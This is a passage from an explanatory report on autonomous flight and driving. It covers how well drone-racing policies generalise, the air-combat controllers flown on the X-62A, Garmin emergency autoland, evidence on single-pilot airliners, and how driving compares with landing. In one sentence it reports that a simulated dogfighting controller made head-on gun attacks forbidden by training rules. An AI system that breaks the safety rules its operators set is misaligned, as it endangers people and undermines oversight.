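| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 4.75 s | 2.94 s | 3.27 s |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 7.51 s | 4.51 s | 4.63 s |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 4.94 s | 3.20 s | 3.51 s |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | crash | 5.14 s | 5.28 s |

Green and colleagues describe the new generalist as 14.52% slower than the course-specific policies. They appear to have divided the difference in lap times by the generalist's time. Dividing by the course-specific policy's time, the more usual way to calculate how much slower something is, gives an average of about 18%, ranging from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney.

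The perfect record on the real courses is consistent with the 30% failure rate in simulation. A policy with a 70% chance of mastering any new course would have about a 25% chance of mastering all four. The four courses may also be easier than average, since the earlier generalist could fly three of them in simulation but hardly any of the full set.

That earlier generalist's success rate depended heavily on the choice of test. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, reported that it succeeded 100% of the time on six unseen courses, both in simulation and on a real drone, but the same method scored 2.4% on the later set of 40. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had reached 97.4% on 1,000 random courses in simulation. Their real drone followed a path that the policy had computed in advance, rather than reacting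 to the gates.

The results of 97.4%, 100% and 69.8% cannot be compared, because the courses, speeds and simulated drones all differed, so they do not show that the field has gone backwards. Green and colleagues add a comparison of three methods on the same courses, but it is biased because 31 of the 40 test courses came from the same generator as the new generalist policy's training courses. The new policy had not seen those 31 courses but had trained on similar ones, whereas the other methods had trained on different kinds of course.

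### Signs of a memorised trajectory

It is surprising at first that the single-course policies scored zero, because each received the positions of the upcoming gates relative to the drone, which in principle was enough to steer towards a gate anywhere. Green and colleagues ran two small experiments to find out why the policies failed.

In the first, they took a policy trained on Figure8 and added a gate directly on the path the drone already flew, so it did not need to change course. The drone passed through the extra gate, became unstable and crashed.

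A policy trained on the BigS course was tested on the Kidney course. The drone turned right through the first gate, although Kidney required a left turn, because the first turn on BigS had been to the right.

The paper concludes that a single-course policy in effect memorises one trajectory. The wrong turn is good evidence for this, because the drone repeated the old manoeuvre even though its inputs showed the next gate elsewhere. The result with the extra gate is more ambiguous, because the gate gave the policy a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar inputs without having memorised a path.

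In a third experiment, the team trained one policy on the four courses in turn. It learned each course well, but as soon as training moved to the next one, its success on the previous one fell to zero and did not recover. Training on many courses is therefore not enough to broaden a policy's ability if it sees them one after another.

### What improved generalisation

The new training method starts with a program that generates courses. It picks random points in a three-dimensional space, keeping them a minimum distance apart, and draws a smooth closed curve through them. It then places gates at equal distances along the curve, facing along the curve, and rejects the course if any gates are too close together or too near the edge of the space. Because the gates lie on the curve, every course has at least one smooth path through all of them. Courses with gates placed completely at random are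 often impossible to fly, so the policy learns little from them.

The policy then trains on 96 courses at once. Each update to the network uses flights from all of them, so a change that helps on one course but greatly worsens performance on the others scores badly overall. This prevents the forgetting that occurred when the policy trained on the courses one after another.

Finally, the training program replaces a course once the policy has stopped improving on it. It cannot simply wait for a certain score, because a good score on an easy course may be out of reach on a hard one. Instead, it takes the last 600 scores on that course and calculates their rank correlation with time, *ρ*, which is near 1 if the scores are rising steadily and near 0 if they are flat. At each update, the chance of replacing the course is:

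*p* = 1/(1 + 1000*ρ*²)

If the scores are flat, *p* is 1 and the program replaces the course immediately. A weak trend of *ρ* = 0.1 reduces the chance of replacement to about 9%, and a clear trend of *ρ* = 0.5 reduces it to 0.4%. The program replaced courses about 3,000 times during training.

Green and colleagues compared versions of the method by dividing success by lap time and averaging the result over the test courses, so a high score required both reliability and speed. The full method scored 0.165. Placing gates at random instead of along the smooth curve roughly halved the score, to 0.081. Compared with never replacing courses, replacing them when learning stalled raised the score by only about 10%, and replacing them at random lowered it slightly.

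Weight decay, a more ordinary technique, seems to have mattered more than the replacement rule. It discourages large weights in the network, which tends to stop the network from fitting its training examples too exactly. Without it, the method scored about 0.11 even with the replacement rule, so adding weight decay raised the score by about half. Giving the network a memory of earlier steps made the result worse.

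The vision policy succeeded nearly as often as the main policy but scored 0.052, less than a third as much, so it must have flown much more slowly.

Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, studied a milder kind of novelty, where the course and gate size were both familiar but their combination was new. Ten courses and ten gate sizes make 100 combinations, which is a lot to train on. The method therefore trains one network to separate the effects of course and gate size, then adds them for a new pair. With broad training coverage, the simulated drone passed 26 of 30 gates in new combinations. When training included little more than one example of each course and each size, it passed 36% to 50%, compared with 3% to 16% for the same network without training to separate the two effects.

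These success rates are per gate, and a drone must pass every gate to complete a lap. At 87% per gate, it would complete a seven-gate lap only about 38% of the time if the outcomes at each gate were independent. So new combinations of familiar conditions can cause many failures.

### Changing the drone

A policy may also have to fly a different drone on the same course. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues tested this in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) with two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch. The smaller drone had about half the larger one's thrust-to-weight ratio and responded less than half as strongly to a command to pitch forwards or backwards.

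The team used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated drone's physical properties during training so that the policy does not depend on exact values. With 20% randomisation, the program multiplies each property by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. The team trained policies for each drone with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% randomisation, and one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones' properties. It counted how many gates each policy passed in flights of up to 12 seconds.

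| Training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own drone, 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| Own drone, 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| Own drone, 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| Own drone, 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

Policies trained without randomisation did at least as well in simulation as those trained with it, but failed within seconds on the real drones. A small amount of randomisation fixed this, and adding more mostly made the drones slower. On both drones, the general policy's average speed was about 10% below that of the fastest successful specialist.

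In simulation, the specialist policies, each trained for one drone, crashed in at least 99.8% of attempts to fly the other, even when training had varied the drone's properties by 30%. The two drones differed by more than 30% in important respects, so this variation did not cover the other drone. The general policy could fly both because the engineers had chosen training ranges that included both. This does not show whether it could fly a third drone outside those ranges.

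However, a controller can sometimes still work outside its training range. The Delft drone completed its fastest lap in Abu Dhabi even though the measured forces sometimes went beyond the 30% range that its engineers used for testing in simulation. Domain randomisation can give some margin, but engineers have to measure how much.

### Whether generality costs speed

Green and colleagues argue that their results count against a strict trade-off between speed and generalisation. They have good evidence that the earlier generalist controller gave up more speed than it needed to. Their new generalist's lap times were 37.73% shorter on the three courses that both could fly, and it succeeded on far more courses.

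The specialists were still faster than the generalist on all four courses. After further training on a single course, the generalist matched or beat the specialist's lap times there, with less than a quarter of the training the specialist needed. General training is therefore a useful starting point, but a team that wants the fastest lap on a known course still gains by training on that course.

The claim also leaves out reliability. The scoring method divides success rate by lap time, so it can favour a fast policy over a slower one that crashes less often. A policy that succeeds on 70% of attempts with laps of 4.2 seconds scores 0.70/4.2, or about 0.167. One that succeeds on 90% with laps of 6 seconds scores only 0.90/6, or 0.15, although it fails a third as often.

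The training reward has a similar tendency. The drone loses 4 points for a crash and earns 1 for each metre of progress. At 15 metres per second, it earns 4 points in about a quarter of a second, although a crash also forfeits the points it would have earned in the rest of the flight. Such a reward makes sense in a race, but for a drone carrying a parcel over a street, engineers would want a far higher penalty and would have to accept slower flight.

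Greater caution can slow a drone only slightly. When Song and colleagues added a reward for passing near the centre of each gate, the crash rate on altered versions of one course fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, while the lap time on the original course rose from 8.32 to 8.48 seconds. It is unknown whether the same change would prevent most of the new generalist's failures. The generalist fails three times in ten, far more often than any aviation standard allows. It also compares poorly with people. Green and colleagues note that even inexperienced pilots can usually get round a new course on their first attempt without crashing.

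The task was also narrow in ways that the success rate does not reflect. On the real courses, motion capture supplied the drone's exact position, and the policy received the exact position of every gate it needed. The vision policy did not receive these positions, but its simulated images showed the next gate at full brightness and later gates progressively dimmer. A drone in an ordinary hall would have to identify the next gate without this cue, from blurred images in changing light.

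The tests did not include other traffic, moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles. Wang and colleagues had tested their earlier policy on a figure-eight course where two gates slid from side to side. The drone succeeded every time when the gates moved at 0.6 metres per second, but only 31% of the time at 0.75. A policy may therefore fail often in conditions only slightly harder than those in which it always succeeds.

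The order of the gates was fixed and every flight had the same purpose, so the drone did not have to choose where to go either. A policy that could fly every possible course would still handle only the control part of a flight.

### The X-62A: from simulated to real air combat

Air combat provides a second case, with a full-sized jet and people on board. In August 2020, a learned controller from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The simulator gave the controller perfect information about its opponent's position and movement. The controller also made head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, though a collision in the simulator would have harmed no one.

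DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved learned controllers to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School had modified for experiments. In the controllers' first flights, in December 2022, the aircraft flew against simulated opponents. The programme reported no major problems, though the controllers did not behave exactly as they had in simulation. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

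Real flight made the conditions harder, because the controller had to deal with imperfect information and the behaviour of an actual jet. It also changed the goal, since the controller had to fight within safety rules and could not simply take the quickest route to a win. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could still switch the controller off, but DARPA said they did not have to do so during the dogfights.

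DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights do not show whether the 5–0 result carried over. They do show that learned controllers could fly close to another aircraft under supervision, but how reliably is much less certain. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if all 21 had gone without failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in seven. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, so the flights did not all test the same system.

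## From automatic landing to a whole flight without a pilot

A racing drone or a fighter in a planned engagement only has to fly well, because people have already decided where it will go and why. On an ordinary flight, someone must also decide whether to continue, where to land if the plan fails, and which warnings to believe. Emergency autoland makes a few of these decisions, but only until the aircraft reaches a runway.

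### What emergency autoland adds to a landing

The American avionics maker Garmin won its first approval for emergency autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 15 aircraft models now offer it. In 2026 these included twin-engined jets for the first time.

The system has to determine whether the pilot can still fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, but otherwise the computer relies on indirect signs. It takes over if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time, and it responds to a loss of cabin pressure, which can leave a pilot unconscious. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains that after a pressure loss the aircraft first descends to 15,000 feet, where the air is thicker, and autoland follows if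 the pilots do not intervene. The computer does not examine the pilot, so it cannot tell an inactive pilot from an incapacitated one.

Next, the system picks an airport. When Garmin launched it in 2019, the company said the choice depended on runway length, distance, fuel, weather, and whether the runway has a satellite-guided approach with vertical guidance. An autopilot following a localiser beam has one error to reduce, but choosing an airport means weighing considerations that can conflict. The nearest runway may be short, the longest may be under a thunderstorm, and the one with the best weather may be beyond a mountain range, so Garmin's engineers had to decide in advance how much each consideration should count.

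The computer then plots a route around high ground and bad weather, while a synthetic voice broadcasts the aircraft's position and intentions on both the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. Near the runway, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear, then lands the aircraft. It brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines so the passengers can get out without walking into a turning propeller.

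Garmin's Autoland broadcasts messages but cannot follow a controller's instructions to slow down or use another runway, so the controller has to move other aircraft out of its way. It relies on satellite navigation, which can be jammed or spoofed. It is also designed for an aircraft that still flies normally. For engine failures, Garmin sells a separate function, Smart Glide, which steers towards an airport within gliding distance but leaves the landing to the pilot.

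### The first real use

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, took off from Aspen in Colorado with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency system took control, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations.

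Both pilots were conscious. In a statement quoted in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots had decided to leave the system on and monitor it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which meant that the pilots could not take back part of the flying and leave the rest to the computer.

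The synthetic voice nevertheless announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The pilot of another aircraft heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency. The airport's controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held back other traffic. Journalists also believed the broadcast, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* had to be updated after the operator explained what had happened.

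The false message did no harm, because clearing the runway was the right response whether the crew were unconscious or busy. But a controller who believed the message might have stopped trying to reach two people who could have answered questions.

The flight was a hard test in that the aircraft crossed high ground in poor weather, but the landing was easier because the wind at the airport was only 6 knots, about 50 degrees off the runway's direction, which gives a crosswind of under 5 knots. According to AvBrief, the crew had already been heading for that airport, so the event is weak evidence of how well the system selects an airport when the obvious one is unsuitable. Most of what is known about events in the cockpit comes from the operator, which had an interest in presenting its crew's decision favourably.

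### One activation in 2,500 aircraft

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Garmin Autoland, but Daleo knew of only one recorded activation in real use (*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). The size of the fleet is no evidence of how reliably the system lands, because a system that has never activated has made no landings.

After one trial without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, because a system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a one in 20 chance of succeeding on its first use. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, that single success gives the next activation a two in three chance of succeeding. Nearly all the grounds for trusting the system therefore come from its certification tests.

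The fleet provides better evidence about unwanted activations. If the system often took over from healthy pilots, owners of the 2,500 aircraft would probably have noticed, although a pilot who switched it off immediately might not have told anyone.

An emergency system can be well worth having even if it fails far too often for daily service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million and that the aircraft then always crashes. A system that fails on one activation in ten reduces the risk to:

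1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million flights

If the same system flew every flight from start to finish, it would crash one flight in ten. It is acceptable in an emergency only because a crash is nearly certain without it and it is rarely needed.

Unwanted activations could undo the benefit. If the system also took over from a healthy pilot once in 100,000 flights, and the pilot let it continue, it would add a risk of one crash in a million flights, as much as the original danger. A healthy pilot can switch the system off, but the King Air crew chose not to. The alternative on that flight was two trained people flying in oxygen masks, so the system had to meet a higher standard than it would with an unconscious pilot.

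Controllers also closed the airport to other traffic for the landing. They can do that for a rare emergency, but not for every arrival.

### Vision-based landing and uncrewed cargo aircraft

Airbus's ATTOL project (autonomous taxi, take-off and landing) used cameras and image recognition to guide an A350 airliner through take-off and landing without radio beams from the ground. Airbus finished the project in June 2020 after more than 500 test flights. About 450 of these only collected video for developing the software. The aircraft took off and landed automatically on six flights, five times per flight.

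A camera lets an aircraft use runways that have no localiser, but it works in a narrower range of weather, because fog that hardly affects a radio receiver can stop a camera from seeing the runway. A system that needs to land anywhere in any weather would have to combine a camera and a radio receiver and recognise which to trust.

DragonFly, which an Airbus research subsidiary flew on an A350 in early 2023, was closer to emergency autoland. The crew simulated an incapacitated pilot, and the aircraft planned a diversion that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. The trials also included automatic landing and help with taxiing. Test pilots were on board throughout, and the trials were meant to demonstrate the technology, not to certify a product.

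Cargo companies have gone further towards removing the pilot, using small aircraft and a remote supervisor. In 2023 the Californian company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan for about 12 minutes with nobody on board while a pilot supervised from a control centre some 50 miles away. The FAA had accepted the company's certification plan that June. The plan lists the tests and analyses the company must complete, so its acceptance is an early stage of certification and does not permit uncrewed deliveries. Xwing, which also automated Caravans, had made 250 autonomous flights and more than 500 automatic landings by June 2024, when the air-taxi company Joby bought its autonomy business.

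The counts are small for claims about whole flights, even if every trial succeeded.

| Trials | Number | Failure rate that a clean record would rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin emergency autoland in real use | 1 activation | Above 95% |
| ATTOL automatic landings | 30 | Above about 10% |
| Xwing autonomous flights | 250 | Above about 1.2% |
| Xwing automatic landings | 500 | Above about 0.6% |

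Safety pilots on test flights can correct a problem before it becomes a failure, so a clean record with a pilot aboard may not support even these bounds for flight without one. The software also changed over the course of the flights counted in the Xwing figures.

### What pilots do during the rest of the flight

The FAA sponsored a review of pilots' contributions to safety to describe the work that an uncrewed airliner would have to take over. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) reviewed 92 publications and then examined 14 accidents that ended better than expected.

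Much of a pilot's work is changing the plan. In one analysis, only 12% of flights kept fully to the published path and heights of a standard arrival route. Pilots estimated that about half of such arrivals at Charlotte, in North Carolina, needed some adjustment, and American Airlines found that weather, air traffic control or technical problems required pilots to depart from standard practice on 42% of flights. Many of these changes are routine and do not avert any danger, and a computer could accept a new route over a data link. But a machine that could fly only the planned route would soon be in difficulty. Emergency autoland avoids this problem because controllers rearrange other traffic around the aircraft.

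Choosing where to divert requires judging future conditions as well as present ones. In an interview cited in the review, a pilot described choosing an alternative airport during a storm. The pilot favoured Washington Dulles, which was open, but colleagues preferred Baltimore because forecasters expected the storm to reach Dulles, and they agreed on Baltimore. A program can compare forecasts too, but someone has to decide how much weight a forecast should carry when an airport is still open.

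Pilots often receive conflicting information. An aircraft's weather radar may differ from the controller's, or its collision-warning display may not match the traffic the controller describes. Sarter and colleagues report that pilots treat such conflicts as normal and choose between sources based on how recent the information is and what they know of each source's weaknesses. The voting systems in earlier autopilots would help little here because they compared channels that measured the same thing in the same way.

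Pilots may need to watch for other aircraft even during an automatic approach. The National Transportation Safety Board chair's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum* describes a near-collision at Austin, Texas, on 4 February 2023. FedEx flight 1432, a Boeing 767, was making a Category III approach in freezing fog, with visibility of about an eighth of a mile. A controller cleared it to land, then cleared a Southwest Airlines 737 to take off from the same runway. The FedEx crew noticed the 737 ahead and climbed away, whereas an autopilot following the landing beams perfectly would have continued towards it. The two aircraft missed each other by less than 200 feet.

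Pilots made their most dramatic rescues after malfunctions. In November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, and the crew received nearly 60 warning messages. They skipped one procedure, which called for moving fuel from the undamaged wing to the other, which was leaking. A computer that carried out every instruction on the screen would have pumped fuel into the leaking wing. The five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit took 50 minutes to work through the relevant checklists.

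Portuguese investigators found that the crew of Air Transat flight 236 opened a valve in 2001 that sent good fuel towards a leak. Both engines later stopped, and the pilots glided their A330 to a runway in the Azores. Everyone survived. The flight is one of the 14 rescues in the FAA study, but it could equally be listed as a case of pilot error.

Sarter and colleagues deliberately left the crews' mistakes out of their analysis, and they found the accidents mainly through an FAA collection of lessons and the airmanship awards of a pilots' union. Their sample therefore shows what good crews can do but not how often crews do it. For contrast, they describe TransAsia flight 235, whose pilots shut down the working engine after the other failed in 2015. Forty-three of the 58 people on board died.

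Extra pilots helped in half of the 14 accidents. On United flight 232 in 1989, an engine failure disabled all the hydraulic controls of a DC-10, and an off-duty instructor helped the crew steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived the crash landing at Sioux City. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this failure so unlikely that the pilots had no procedure for it.

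Engineers later automated the crew's solution. In 1995 a NASA team landed an MD-11, a successor to the DC-10, using software that steered with engine thrust alone. Software can therefore steer this way, but nobody had written the program before flight 232. The argument from that flight is that an aircraft without pilots would have to cope with the next failure that nobody has foreseen.

Some of the study's other arguments for keeping pilots are more dated. It relied partly on a 2021 article about the shortcomings of AI, and on an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod when someone stuck a paper label on it. AI has improved a great deal since, although better performance on other tasks would not by itself show that a machine could handle flight 32. The study's evidence from accident histories does not depend on those examples.

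### Accidents that leave no record

The crew's actions are listed as a cause in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, according to figures cited in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues. This does not show that removing pilots would prevent most accidents.

An invented example shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. In a million flights, aircraft suffer 1,000 dangerous malfunctions. Pilots deal with 990 of them and fail on 10, which end in crashes. Pilots also crash 15 aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. Investigators count 25 accidents and blame pilots for 15, or 60%. If automation replaces the pilots and resolves a share *a* of the malfunctions, then:

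accidents without pilots = 1,000 × (1 − *a*)

The automation has to resolve 97.5% of the malfunctions to keep the total at 25 crashes. If there were only 100 malfunctions and pilots resolved 90 of them, the accident record would be identical, with 25 crashes and 60% blamed on pilots, but automation would need to resolve only 75%. Nobody can use accident reports to tell the two cases apart, because the reports leave out the malfunctions that ended safely.

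The pilots who overrode the faulty autothrottle at Damascus, the day before the Amsterdam crash, did not report it. Because they succeeded, the autothrottle appeared more reliable than it was, and there was no record of their contribution. A machine's service record always depends partly on the people who correct its errors.

According to the NASA-led report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), organisations rarely collect or analyse data on the correct actions of pilots and controllers. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), written by a NASA team and published by the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest union of airline pilots, argues for collecting them. The most useful figure would be the total missing from the example, a count of all malfunctions and other threats and their outcomes. Flight recorders could supply part of this, such as the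 fact that thrust came back at 1,400 feet, but they would not always show who noticed the problem or why.

Trained observers in cockpits can supply some of the reasons, and airlines including American and Cathay Pacific have begun programmes to study normal flights. Pilots also file voluntary reports, but they choose what to report, and airlines keep much of the material confidential. Even a complete count of rescues would not show what automation could have done in the pilots' place. To find out, engineers would have to reproduce the recorded malfunctions in a simulator and count how many the automation resolved alone.

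### NASA's crew-size experiment

To measure what a second pilot contributes, NASA and the FAA tested 18 two-pilot crews from five airlines in a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. The pilots flew from Denver to Albuquerque in normal conditions and with six different malfunctions. Some flights had two pilots throughout. On others, one pilot flew alone, or one was resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, when the malfunction began.

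Kramer and colleagues analysed one malfunction, a leak in one of the aircraft's main hydraulic systems about five minutes before the descent. It occurred on six flights with each crew arrangement. If the pilot was using the autopilot on the failed side, the leak also disconnected it, but a second autopilot remained available.

All 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque, but single pilots and crews with a resting member took about three times as long as full crews to start the right checklist. The experiment kept the resting pilot out of the cockpit for two minutes, and without that delay those crews were about as quick as full crews. Single pilots were slower because they had to fly by hand while finding the page. The differences in how long the groups then took to complete the checklist were not statistically significant.

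The most worrying flights don't show up in the averages. One pilot flying alone selected the wrong autopilot mode while arranging to hold, and lost nearly 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before realising. Another was so occupied with the checklist that the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes without anyone actively flying it. The aircraft was well trimmed and stayed within the controller's clearance, but the pilot had not expected the descent. A second pilot would probably have noticed in both cases.

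A returning pilot can also introduce errors. On one flight the first officer did not say how far he had got through the checklist, and the captain started in the wrong place. They missed two items, including switching off pumps that could overheat and start a fire.

Pilots rated safety on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The median rating for handling the failure alone was 5, though workload ratings did not differ significantly between arrangements. With six flights per arrangement, the experiment could detect only large differences. Six safe landings by single pilots are compatible with a crash rate as high as 39%.

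Kramer and colleagues concluded that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of automation. The experiment supports this for the present 737, which Boeing designed, along with its checklists, for two pilots. The pilots had no special training for flying it alone. The experiment did not test how one pilot would do in a cockpit designed for one.

Results from the other malfunctions are similar, but the evidence is also limited. Sarter and colleagues report that when the airspeed readings disagreed, 67% of full crews noticed the warning light before a louder alarm sounded, compared with 56% of crews with a resting member and 33% of single pilots. They also describe a 2019 experiment by Faulhaber in which a single pilot forgot the landing gear and crashed. Pilots in two-person crews made similar mistakes, but their colleagues caught them.

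A 2014 experiment is more encouraging for those who want to move the second pilot to the ground. Lachter and colleagues put the two pilots of a crew in separate rooms, connected only by sound, and found little difference in measured performance or workload. The pilots still preferred to sit together, and were less sure who had done what when they were apart. But each remote pilot attended to only one aircraft, whereas the savings from ground support depend on sharing a pilot between several.

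### The dispute over one pilot in the cruise

Airliner crews have been shrinking for decades. The de Havilland Comet of 1952 carried four, the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 carried three, and the Airbus A350 carries two, according to *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) by Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute. The institute said that cost was the original reason for moving to one pilot, and that a possible pilot shortage was becoming more important. Embraer had promised single-pilot capability by 2025, and Airbus had suggested its A350 freighter as a candidate, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. Embraer's date has passed, and the two-pilot rule is still in force.

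Pilot unions reject the comparison with earlier cuts in crew size. ALPA argues that when airlines removed the radio operator and the flight engineer, two people could still check each other, but a lone pilot has no such backup. At its *Front and Center Air Safety Forum* (2023), the union called the European proposal for one pilot in the cruise an attempt to put profit before safety. Union members' jobs and manufacturers' sales are both at stake, so neither side's motives help much in judging who is right. The argument about redundancy is sound but limited, because a machine or a person on the ground might do some of the checking.

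ALPA also claims that more than a decade of NASA and FAA research shows that the risks of single-pilot flying far outweigh its benefits. The research does not support so strong a claim. The hydraulic experiment did not measure benefits, and it compared crews in a cockpit that nobody had adapted for single-pilot flying.

The aircraft in EASA's research was better suited to the proposal. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how Dutch and German aerospace researchers tested nine crews in an A350 simulator in September 2024. While the captain rested outside the cockpit, the first officer flew alone and faced either a worsening medical emergency in the cabin or a double hydraulic failure. A pilot returning from rest was supposed to wait 15 minutes before helping, to allow for grogginess.

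Workload was less of a problem than one might expect. All nine first officers carried out the initial actions for the hydraulic failure alone, with the autopilot still working. Several pilots said that the A350 made this manageable and that an older Airbus would have been much harder. These results give some support to the manufacturers, although three of the nine pilots reported mental workload between 8 and 10, near or at their limit.

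Decision-making suffered more, because the procedure left the first officer to either decide alone or lose time waiting for the captain. In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer chose a diversion airport before the captain had returned and recovered, and four of those eight crews changed the choice once the captain was back on duty. Another first officer did wait, and kept flying towards Iceland with a double hydraulic failure, getting further from airports in the British Isles.

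One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, perhaps by mistake. The results ruled out every nearby runway, so they flew about another hour to London.

Rutten and colleagues treat these as signs of possible hazards, not as estimates of how often they would occur. Nobody in the experiment slept, so the pilots who returned were fresher than they would be on a real night flight. Most of them also began helping before the 15 minutes were up. Both probably made the arrangement look better than it would be in service. But the crews were new to the procedure, and practice might have removed some of the confusion.

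Several pilots asked for a computer that would suggest a diversion airport after considering weather and landing performance. Emergency autoland already makes this kind of choice for small aircraft, and DragonFly tried it on an A350. Such a computer could be useful for advising a conscious pilot long before anyone trusted it to act alone. EASA concluded that it could not recommend the change with current cockpits, which does not rule it out for cockpits with tools like this.

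The case of an incapacitated pilot gives an idea of how reliable a replacement would have to be. Sarter and colleagues cite an Australian figure of one pilot incapacitation in 34,000 flights. If either pilot is equally likely to be affected, a given pilot becomes incapacitated about once in 68,000 flights. The chance of losing both on the same flight, if the causes are independent, is:

(1/68,000)² ≈ 1 in 4.6 billion

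The causes are sometimes shared, as with a loss of cabin pressure, so the true risk is higher, and many incapacitations are mild or brief. But an airline with 1,000 single-pilot flights a day would still lose its only pilot about every 68 days. Suppose that it accepts one resulting crash in 10 million flights. Its emergency system could then fail on at most:

68,000/10,000,000 = 0.68% of activations, or about one in 147

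Demonstrating this from real use alone would take about 440 activations without a failure, by the rule of three. This covers only flights on which the pilot is unable to act, not those on which a conscious pilot selects the wrong mode and there is no second pilot to notice.

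## How driving differs from landing

A driverless car has to make the kind of decisions that pilots still make in airliners, and it has to make them every few seconds on streets that nobody has cleared for it. But if it can't decide, it can usually stop, which an airliner can't do in flight.

| Feature | Automatic landing | Driving in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Radio beams and a radio altimeter supply position and height | The car works out its path from cameras, other sensors and usually a map |
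| Other users | Controllers keep the runway clear and, in fog, protect the beams | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians share the road |
| Rules | A fixed procedure with written limits | Traffic law, plus people who may overrule it |
| Objects to recognise | None | Anything that might be in a street |
| Time to react | About 9 seconds from the start of the flare to touchdown | Often a second or two |
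| Sites | Equipped runways with known ground in front of them | Every street in the service area, including those under repair |
| Maintenance | The airline maintains the aircraft and the airport monitors the beams | An owner or company maintains the car, and the city maintains the road |
| Operator training | Crews train specially for landing in fog | Few drivers train with their car's automation, and a robotaxi has no driver |
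| Safe state after a failure | Stopped on a runway, which may be minutes away | Stopped, preferably off the road |

Most of these features make the aircraft's task easier, because other people have done much of the work before the landing begins. For example, airport staff can switch off a faulty radio beam, but a street stays open when its lane lines fade, so the car has to detect the problem itself. A company can map every street in a city, but roadworks may change one the next day.

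### An open scene and a brake

*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) gives the autopilot as an example of automation that performs preset tasks with little understanding of a changing environment. Understanding the changing environment is most of a driver's job in a city, which makes driving much harder to automate than landing.

The ability to stop makes it easier. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour can brake to a halt in about 2 seconds and 13 metres. An aircraft that has just joined the localiser nine nautical miles from the runway has about four minutes of flying left, even if everything goes to plan. Suppose that the main system in each vehicle fails and a backup takes over, and that the backup itself fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails before the vehicle has stopped or landed is:

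- car: 2 seconds ÷ 10,000 hours ≈ 1 in 18 million
- aircraft: 4 minutes ÷ 10,000 hours ≈ 1 in 150,000

The same backup is therefore about 120 times as likely to fail in the aircraft as in the car. The car's backup can also be simpler, since it may only have to brake in a straight line, whereas the Trident's remaining channels had to finish the landing. However, being able to stop helps only if the car detects that something is wrong, and a car that confidently mistakes a lorry for open sky will keep driving.

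### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car can still be in someone's way. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places, such as in front of an ambulance on its way to a shooting, or in a cluster of about ten in narrow streets. They chose these cases to illustrate a problem, so the collection does not show how often it happens.

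Whether a car should stop depends on where it is. If only crashes count, and they are equally severe, stopping is the better choice when:

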